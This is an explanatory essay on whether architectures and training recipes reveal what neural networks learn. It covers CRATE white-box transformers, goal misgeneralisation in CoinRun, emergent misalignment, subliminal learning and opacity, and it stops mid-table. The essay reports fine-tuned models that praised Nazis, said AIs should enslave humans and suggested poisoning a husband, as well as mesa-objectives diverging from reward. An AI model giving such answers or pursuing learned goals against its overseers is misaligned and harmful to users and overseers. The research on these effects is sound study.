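Lowering the first part, e − 1, compresses by pulling e down towards 1, while lowering the second part, −½(e − 1)², pushes e up. A layer without the first part follows only the second, so it doesn't compress.

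For a single token consisting of one number, z = 0.5, with γ and κ equal to 1, the rate is ½ ln(1 + z²), or about 0.11. An exact gradient step subtracts 0.4, which lowers z to 0.1 and the rate to about 0.005. In the layer without shrinking, the token can attend only to itself, so the layer adds 0.5, which raises z to 1 and the rate to about 0.35.

Hu and colleagues saw the same effect at a realistic size. They passed 196 random tokens through 12 attention layers, with random subspaces and no sparse-coding steps, and every layer increased the coding rate.

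The working version of CRATE departs from the derivation in another way. The formula for MSSA uses the matrices Uₖ twice, once to project the tokens and once to map the results back. Yu and colleagues replaced the second use with a separate matrix, W, which training can set freely. Hu and colleagues write that W improves performance but "contaminates the framework". They compared four versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 categories.

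| Version | How it treats the attention output | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Follows the formula for MSSA | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | Subtracts the attention term, so that the step compresses | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-T | Adds it, with the output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | Adds it, with the free matrix W | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Correcting the sign raised accuracy by 5 points on one benchmark and 12 on the other, which is evidence that the objective is a useful guide. But the two versions with changes not derived from the objective did better still, so the derivation does not fully explain the most accurate network in the table.

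### Training moves the network away from its objective

A faulty attention step might not matter if the layer as a whole still improved the objective. To check, Hu and colleagues measured all the terms together after each of the 12 layers, with the signs reversed so that lower is better:

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z; U) − R(Z)

In networks with random weights, Rᶜ fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the rest. The attention step alone raises Rᶜ, so Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparse-coding step does some of the compressing. The design therefore does roughly what Yu and colleagues intended, but not for the reason they gave.

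Training then raised the measure at nearly every layer in all four versions. The only exceptions were in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses so much that it discards useful information, and that learning partly undoes this compression to suit the task.

This casts serious doubt on whether the objective describes what a trained model does. A network with random weights has learned nothing about photographs, yet by this measure it satisfies the objective better than a trained network. The early fall in the measure comes from the algorithmic form, and training adds something other than better optimisation of sparse rate reduction.

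The result seems to conflict with the finding that training improved both compression and sparsity. But Yu and colleagues plotted Rᶜ and the non-zero entries separately, without R(Z). Both could fall during training while the combined measure rose, if R(Z) fell by more. The experiments also used different datasets, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is real.

Part of the explanation may be that CRATE has two objectives. Sparse rate reduction determines the operations in each layer, but Yu and colleagues trained the weights with the cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent changes U, D and W to make the correct category more probable, and the loss has no term for the coding rate.

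### Where the objective does help

Hu and colleagues also found evidence in favour of the objective. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the version of CRATE, batch size, learning rate, width and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They tested whether networks with a lower measure had a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new pictures and the loss on training pictures.

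Among networks of one width, the rank correlation was 0.445, so in about 72 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties, the network with the lower measure also had the smaller gap. None of the other 22 measures had a higher correlation, though one based on how confidently a network classifies its examples came close, at 0.415. Hu and colleagues describe such correlations as a sign of a causal relationship. That claim is too strong, because the version of CRATE could affect both the measure and the gap. They also chose to highlight this width because its correlations were clearer.

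A more direct test added the measure to the training loss as a penalty. Accuracy rose for all four versions on both benchmarks. The largest gain was 1.13 percentage points, for CRATE-C on CIFAR-100, and the smallest was 0.03 points, or three of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The working version of CRATE gained 0.12 points on each benchmark. The consistent direction is encouraging, but gains this small could easily depend on the random seed.

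Yu and colleagues had specified exactly what objective CRATE's attention step was meant to serve, so Hu and colleagues could also show that the step worked against it. They note that the same measure is not properly defined for a standard transformer, which has no single set of subspaces U to measure against.

### Are the neurons easier to explain?

A derived architecture could still make learned content easier to find, even if it doesn't reveal it directly. Bai and Ma (2024) tested this in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* by adapting CRATE to text and comparing it with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained both architectures from scratch on the same data, with one to 12 layers.

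CRATE was worse than GPT-2 at predicting text. When both models had three layers and about 7 million weights, CRATE's loss was 3.46 and GPT-2's was 3.11, so GPT-2 typically gave the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability. At 12 layers CRATE also did somewhat worse, though it had only two-thirds as many weights as GPT-2.

To score how explainable the neurons were, Bai and Ma used a method with two further language models:

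1. One model reads passages marked with a neuron's activity and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. The other model sees only the explanation and some passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, averaged over neurons and multiplied by 100.

A score of 100 means the predictions rose and fell exactly with the neurons' activity, and 0 means they were no help. Bai and Ma used three versions of the test. Two came from OpenAI and use 64-token passages. One of these mixes passages that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, and the other uses only random ones. The third version came from Anthropic and uses much shorter passages. Each cell in the table gives CRATE's score and then GPT-2's.

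| Layers | OpenAI, top and random | OpenAI, random only | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

Bai and Ma emphasise a 103 per cent improvement, from 3.14 to 6.36 at six layers. At 12 layers, CRATE led by less than half a point on two of the three tests, and with one layer it lost on all three.

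These scores are also very low. A score of 6.36 is a correlation of 0.0636, which accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity. Even a doubled score leaves almost all of a typical neuron's activity unexplained, at least by explanations of this kind.

Some of CRATE's lead may depend on which model makes the predictions. Bai and Ma mainly used the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, but they repeated part of the test with the 70-billion version. With the smaller predictor, the two-layer networks' average scores on the top-and-random test were about 7.8 for CRATE and 4.4 for GPT-2. With the larger one they were 7.3 and 7.1, so the lead almost disappeared. CRATE still led at six layers, although GPT-2's first layer scored higher than CRATE's. Bai and Ma say the choice of predictor does not affect their essential conclusions, which is hard to accept for the two-layer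 networks.

There are other reasons to be cautious about crediting the derivation. The published code for the language version again has a free output matrix. The design is meant to produce sparse activity, but the activity Bai and Ma scored was denser in CRATE than in GPT-2. They explain that the measurements are not equivalent, because CRATE's include information carried over from earlier layers. On the Anthropic test, dictionary learning applied afterwards to GPT-2 produced more explainable units than either architecture had alone.

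Some neurons were much clearer than average. One in the three-layer CRATE, with a score of about 44, responded to text about gene expression in cancer cells. Bai and Ma learned this by running text through the trained network and examining the results, exactly as they did for GPT-2.

### What perfect optimisation would leave open

Suppose someone fixed the attention step, removed the free matrix and trained a CRATE whose layers optimised sparse rate reduction perfectly. We would know that each layer gathers tokens into subspaces and describes them with few patterns, but not which tokens belong together or what the patterns are, because training determines U and D.

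The derivation leaves much to training. In the smallest CRATE, each of the 12 layers has a 384 × 384 matrix for the subspaces, another for the dictionary, and a third, W. Together these matrices hold about 5.3 million of the network's 6.09 million weights. Without W, the subspace and dictionary matrices would still hold 3.5 million.

Yu and colleagues recognise this division, distinguishing the forward pass, which optimises the representation, from training, which learns the subspaces and dictionaries from data. They say that the learned matrices "retain their interpretation" as subspaces and dictionaries. That interpretation describes a matrix's role but not what the matrix encodes, so it would be equally correct for a network trained on birds, X-rays or forged signatures.

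A better analysis of the objective could not supply the missing meanings either. In the two-token example, (1, 0) might stand for a patch of fur and (0, 1) for a patch of grass, or the reverse, and every number in the table would be the same. R and Rᶜ also stay the same if all the tokens and subspaces are rotated together. The sparsity term changes under most rotations, but not when the coordinates are swapped. The objective depends only on the tokens' positions relative to one another and to the subspaces, so it has the same value for two networks that arrange different content in the same geometry.

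*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²), the objective from which CRATE's descends. Like CRATE's objective, MCR² rewards representations that are spread out overall and compact within groups, but its groups are the labelled categories and it has no sparsity term.

In a hypothetical set of photographs, every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. One network uses only the bird and outputs (1, 0) for waterbirds and (0, 1) for landbirds. Another uses only the background and outputs (1, 0) for water and (0, 1) for land. Their outputs on these photographs are identical, so both reach the best possible MCR² score. On new photographs of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the first network classifies every bird correctly and the second gets every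 one wrong.

The problem persists when the background usually, but not always, matches the bird. If it matches in 99 per cent of the training pictures, a classifier that relies on the background is wrong on 1 per cent of them. When the association reverses, the classifier is wrong on 99 per cent, but the representation's coding score does not change.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a real image network with MCR² on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which 95 per cent of the training birds appear on the matching background. On test pictures with mismatched backgrounds, the network classified 46.8 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing. For waterbirds on land, it classified only 10.9 per cent correctly. Maps of which pixels affected the output suggested that the network relied on the background, much as the lipstick detector had learned to rely on the eyes.

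This evidence concerns the parent objective and an ordinary image network, so it doesn't establish that CRATE would make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues also show that, in their simple model, a network that reached the exact optimum would classify correctly if every combination of bird and background occurred at least occasionally in training. Networks that came arbitrarily close to the optimum could still fail, and the proof doesn't show which kind gradient descent would find. Like many other training objectives, this one doesn't determine whether the network classifies by the bird or the background, though a designer might expect it to because it was chosen for its interpretability.

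### Later white-box transformers

Researchers have continued to develop CRATE, and some have closed gaps between the derivation and the working network. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe several earlier successors in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*. CRATE-α improves the sparse-coding step so that the network works better at large sizes, and the Token Statistics Transformer uses an attention step whose compute grows linearly with the number of tokens.

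In their own version, Bai and colleagues address the mismatch between CRATE's two objectives by moving R(Z) out of the layers and into the training loss. For this they use LeJEPA, a method that rewards evenly spread representations and needs no labels. They then derive the layers from the remaining terms with a different optimisation algorithm. The new layer has no dictionary, and its update starts out with the shrinking of Z that CRATE's layer left out. The model has about 31 per cent fewer weights than CRATE and nearly the same accuracy (88.88 per cent against 89.18 on CIFAR-10, and 63.54 against 63.56 on CIFAR-100). Its form matches its objective more closely than CRATE's does, but training still sets a separate group of subspaces for every layer. Training also adjusts how much each part of the update counts, so the trained layers need not follow the derived algorithm exactly.

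For text, *PRISM* (Huang, 2026) derives a transformer that separates signal from noise, but the subspaces for each "are unknown and must be learned end-to-end". Huang acknowledges that the idea of noise may not apply directly to language, and reinterprets the signal as meaning that depends on distant words and the noise as local grammar and repetition. This interpretation does not come from the derivation. Huang encouraged the network to learn this division by giving the two kinds of attention different sensitivities to distance, then looked for it in the trained network's attention patterns. The results are preliminary, and one comparison on simple stories compared a 50-million-weight PRISM with a 22-million-weight GPT-2.

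The original claim also still appears in the literature. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) calls CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable", and *Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (2025) extends the approach to radio signals. A textbook co-written by several of CRATE's creators, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), presents modern deep networks in general as unrolled optimisation and derives a version of CRATE for sequences such as text. Yet according to *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026), theoretical understanding even of how MCR² behaves under optimisation "remains limited", because the objective is so complicated.

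### When training discovers the algorithm

An optimisation algorithm can also appear in a transformer that nobody designed to contain one. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer without the softmax can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its prompt. When they trained small transformers on linear regression problems, the trained networks behaved very much like this construction.

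Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks for the partner of 3. A person could fit the model y = wx by starting at w = 0 and taking one gradient step of size 0.2:

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

The prediction for 3 is then 6. An attention layer can get the same answer without calculating w. It multiplies each example's output by the similarity between that example's input and the new one, then adds up the results:

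0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

This is a kernel machine whose training examples are in the prompt. Unlike in CRATE, the algorithm is part of what the network learns, so von Oswald and colleagues had to compare trained networks with their construction to find out what the networks had learned.

Knowing that a network performs gradient descent on its prompt is not enough to predict its answers. In the regression problems, the researchers decided which numbers were inputs and which were outputs. If a large language model did something similar with ordinary text, its weights would also determine which parts of the text served as examples and which of their features it compared.

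## Does knowing the training recipe reveal what was learned?

A network learns most of its content in training, and its architecture and objective alone don't specify that content. A full recipe also includes the data and starting weights, and in one sense this is enough, since anyone who reruns microgpt should get essentially the same weights. But people usually want to predict from the recipe, before running it, what the model will do, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

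### Several solutions to one training set

A model with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, might be trained only on examples where x₁, x₂ and the correct output are equal. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. But for a new input of (1, 0), the output is w₁, which could be any number.

The rest of the recipe determines which solution training finds. Gradient descent starting from weights (0, 0) raises both equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). If it starts from (1, 0), the weights never change because the loss is already zero. If an engineer records x₂ in units that double its value, training from (0, 0) stops at (0.2, 0.4). The output for the input (1, 0) is 0.5, 1 or 0.2, depending on choices that have nothing to do with the task.

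The training recipe is enough to work out in advance what a model with two weights will learn, but nobody can do this for a large network. Even small networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms that give the same answers.

### Training objective and learned goal

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This does not by itself show that high reward is the trained model's goal.

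Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. People shaped the bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap does not search for ways to do so. Training could, however, produce a neural network that does search, by generating possible plans and picking the ones that score well by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard the mesa-objective. Unlike the base objective, which programmers write and use for training, the mesa-objective is not written by anyone and can be anything that leads to good results in training.

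Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with either goal would navigate competently, but to different places. The reward function could not correct an agent that headed for the red objects, because a model's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training has finished. (Some arguments about scheming start by counting the goals that would do well in training.)

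Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but training has not strengthened any computation about pressing it. Turner also argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin, just as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

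According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably settle on behaviour that maximises reward, but thinks the proofs need conditions no real agent could meet, such as trying every action. A later note limits Turner's essay to methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly. Turner convincingly warns that people can't establish a model's goal by pointing to its reward function. Whether reward becomes a particular model's goal is a separate, empirical question.

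### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations with trained agents. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

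*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59 per cent of levels when the coin was placed randomly. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so most of the coins the trained agent got were probably just in its path.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and increasing the percentage reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The reward function stayed the same, so a small change in the training data changed the goal the agent learned.

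A designer who noticed that the coin was always on the right could have listed both possible goals, but would have had to guess which one the agent would learn. Another of the experiments rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line. When they later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, though the reward had never favoured colour over shape.

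Two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different things from the same levels and rewards. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

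These results concern small game-playing networks, and "move right" describes their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### Insecure code and a general change of character

In CoinRun, the unintended goal was at least visible in the training levels. In language models, training has also changed behaviour that the new data did not cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Each example paired a request for code with a flawed answer, and nothing in the example pointed out the flaw.

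According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then praised the Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of a larger set. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. Betley and colleagues called the phenomenon emergent misalignment.

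*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. These controls suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

Experts seem not to have expected this. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the team surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing. *On emergent misalignment* quotes a critic who later called the result unsurprising, and a reply from Owain Evans, a member of the team, that the surveyed researchers had not expected it. Asking people before they know the result is much better evidence of what they expected than asking them afterwards, though Evans's reply gives no figures.

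The effect is real but less general than the first reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20 per cent figure came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one random seed but not another. The number of training steps also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before the researchers could detect any broader misalignment. Predicting the outcome would therefore have required knowing the model's size, the number of training steps and perhaps the seed, as well as the data.

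Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same kind of result by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They found an internal feature, which they called a toxic persona, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned as well. So GPT-4o could already represent something like a malicious character before the fine-tuning, and the new data made that representation more active. After insecure-code training, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

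### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

A careful reader of the insecure code might at least have been suspicious. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where the data look harmless, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main design:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a particular animal and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
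2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

With the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent when the student kept its usual system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation).

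The result depended heavily on how the student trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how thin the long matrices B and A are, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. The share of answers mentioning wolves was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. At rank 32, it fell to 12.9 per cent if the researchers removed the system prompt before asking. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

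Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait at all. Suppose the teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and the teacher gets its trait from a small change εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent to match the teacher's output on some input x. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, the step is approximately:

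δ = ηε(∇f(x)·Δ)∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) lists the effect of each weight on the output at x. To see how far the step goes in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with Δ:

δ·Δ = ηε(∇f(x)·Δ)²

A square cannot be negative, so for any x, the student never moves away from the teacher in this direction. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that when the product is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, even if the examples do not contain the trait.

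For example, in the two-weight model, suppose the student starts with weights (0, 0) and the teacher has weights (1, 0). Let the input (1, 0) stand for the question about animals. On an unrelated input, (0.6, 0.8), the teacher outputs 0.6. One training step on that input with η = 1 moves the student's weights to (0.36, 0.48), and its output there now matches the teacher's. The step also raises the student's answer to the question about animals from 0 to 0.36, although the student never trained on that question.

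A nonlinear network with different starting weights would have different gradients, so the square would become the product of two different numbers, which could be negative. The theorem also covers only a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same alignment later in training, but reports that the alignment persisted in an experiment with handwritten digits.

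In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much shared starting weights matter in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models that exists in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than any control student to name the target animal, and how much higher their probability of naming it typically was than a control's.

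| What teacher and student had in common | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but in Pythia they helped a lot. In OLMo, another model family, they made no clear difference unless the teacher and student were the same model.

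Other parts of the recipe are in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the effect needed both LoRA and an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without either, though in a much smaller model.

### What inspecting the data can find

The number data never mentions wolves, but it does contain a trace of them. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. An inspector could notice that certain numbers were unusually common. But to link those numbers to an animal, the inspector would have to know how a particular model associates the two, which is part of what that model has learned.

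Knowing which model generated a dataset, and with what instructions, is therefore more useful than reading the dataset closely. Some risk remains even with this knowledge, since traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teachers had favourite colours, and a student's preference for a related colour sometimes rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite.

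Inspecting a model's trained weights may be an easier way to find out what it learned than studying its training recipe. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying a trait from the student's LoRA correction without access to the training data.

### Steering the outcome by changing the recipe

A training recipe can still be informative enough to act on. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, with an instruction in each example that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the models very rarely gave misaligned answers. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already makes bad answers likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

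Wichers and colleagues found support for this idea in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In a simplified setting, they measured how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, and this predicted how training with the instruction would affect the trait. A developer can therefore test an instruction without first training a model with it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions fail such a test, possibly because the original model refuses to follow them.

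The method seems to change when a trait appears more than whether the model learns it. Tan and colleagues could easily bring the misalignment back by telling the model that it was evil, and to some extent by telling it that it wrote insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other remedies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3 per cent when they told the model to give its answer as a Python string.

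Dubiński and colleagues also revisited one of the original controls, in which a model is trained on insecure code that users had requested for education. After this training, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training. The researchers knew which cues to try because they knew what was in the training data. In this case, knowing the recipe helped them choose what to test but did not let them predict the result.

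### How specific are the predictions?

Some studies try to predict which questions will bring out misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran models on the training prompts before any fine-tuning and averaged the internal activations. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 other prompts were from this average. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is strong, but it is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts are probably harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a different method and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between individual questions.

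Li and colleagues also found that data in the form of code produced on average about half as much misalignment as data with the same content in the form of advice. They doubt that a single evil persona explains all the cases, because the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar between models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated between the medical models and models trained on insecure code (−0.04).

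For subliminal learning, Blank and colleagues predicted which of 16 animals a student would come to prefer. They took the average change that the teacher's instruction made to its activations and added it to the original model. If this made the model name an animal more often, the preference for that animal tended to transfer better to the student, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals the addition had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred.

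All three methods use the model's activations from before fine-tuning. The starting weights are part of the recipe, but they already hold what the model learned in earlier training. The methods therefore use what the model has already learned to predict what it will learn in fine-tuning, and they could not make these predictions from the code and data alone.

Predicting from the earlier training data is harder. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the data from which models first learned language. This changed the models' ordinary tendencies, but all four still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial task and controlled how often the undesirable behaviour occurred in the initial training. More of that behaviour made later misalignment spread more widely for a hard version of the task but had little effect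 for an easy one.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest test, a benchmark covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, such as deception or flattery. The task is to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure. The test questions involve stronger models than those used to develop the forecasts, and different datasets. Leading language models did little better than guessing when simply asked for a forecast. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

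Chen and colleagues did better by having a language model investigate the dataset and score how strongly it encouraged bad behaviour. They then combined the scores with how common each failure was and how the model behaved beforehand. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, this method gave the first a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, a useful but modest improvement on the score of about 0.17 from always predicting 22 per cent, the approximate share of test cases that were failures.

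The forecasts are also less specific than the questions. The method gives a dataset's content one score for how strongly it encourages any of the failures and another for how strongly it encourages the particular failure in question. It relied almost entirely on the first score, so it mainly forecasts whether a dataset will make a model worse, rather than how. The method also depends on a reader finding something wrong in the examples, and a reader would find nothing wrong in a list of numbers, even if training on it passed on a preference for wolves.

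## Why is learned content hard to read?

Researchers usually cannot tell what a model learned, even with full access to its weights and training history. They have proposed several reasons: nobody assigns meanings to the weights, there are so many weights, the subject matter is complex, and engineers design networks in ways that make them hard to read. These explanations suggest different remedies. Smaller models would help if the number of weights is the problem, but a new design would not help much if the problem is the complexity of the subject matter.

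### How a network learns and what it has learned

In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge argued that the opacity of deep learning has two dimensions, which he calls h-opacity and w-opacity. H-opacity concerns how a network learns, meaning how training changes the network's function in response to data. W-opacity concerns what it learned, meaning the features of the data that it now relies on.

Boge counts them as independent because researchers can study each with its own set of variables, and the two sets describe different aspects of the process. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, studied the first by training networks to classify patterns of dots on a sphere and measuring how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct output. The networks first gained information about the output and then shed redundant information about the input, though later work found that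 this depends on the type of unit. The dots could have stood for almost anything, so the result is about how networks learn.

Boge's other example comes from particle physics. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek studied networks that separated collisions involving a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. To find out what the networks relied on, they removed one physical quantity at a time. The new particle's collisions might cluster around a certain mass, for example. To remove that clue, the physicists reweighted the data so that every mass was equally common, then checked how far performance fell.

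In one version of the theory, the network could not tell the collisions apart once the physicists removed the mass. In another, where the new particle interacted only with left-handed particles, the network could still tell them apart to some extent without the mass. It did no better than guessing once the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. The physicists learned what the networks used without looking at how the weights changed during training.

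These examples show that people can investigate one dimension without the other. Progress on one may still help with the other, and Boge accepts that many methods reduce both.

Boge also makes the stronger claim that the second dimension is special to deep learning. A scientist who simulates a spring starts with an equation in which one symbol stands for the spring's position and another for friction. A neural network's weights are just numbers that training adjusts, so people have to work out afterwards what the network learned. Baldi and colleagues found that deep networks did well with only basic measurements of particle tracks. They improved only modestly when they also received quantities that physicists had derived from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed before reaching the detector. Other algorithms depended much more on the derived quantities. The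 deep networks had apparently learned much the same information from the basic measurements.

In both physics studies, the data were simulated and the researchers already knew which quantities to try. Boge is more concerned about a network that learns without labels and finds traces of something nobody expected. If explaining the discovery takes a concept that physicists don't yet have, they could test every quantity they can name and still miss what the network learned. On this view, content can be unreadable because the reader lacks the right concept, even if the network is well organized.

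In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim (2026) uses Boge's distinction to sort methods for explaining AI systems, and argues that many mainly make the computation more visible while leaving the learned structure largely unexplained. People who want to trust a model because they can explain it would therefore need access to the learned structures that produce its outputs, as well as a record of good predictions.

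### Size and the order of training

Anders Søgaard asked in 2024 which properties of neural networks are enough to make them opaque. He calls a model inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. A model is training-opaque if the experts cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. A doctor could explain a cancer diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on a scan or by saying that past patients with identical symptoms had cancer.

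Søgaard's test adds one property of neural networks to a small, transparent model. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient to cause opacity. The starting models are short decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which use simple frequencies from the data to weigh each input separately and then combine the results.

| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
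|---|---|---|
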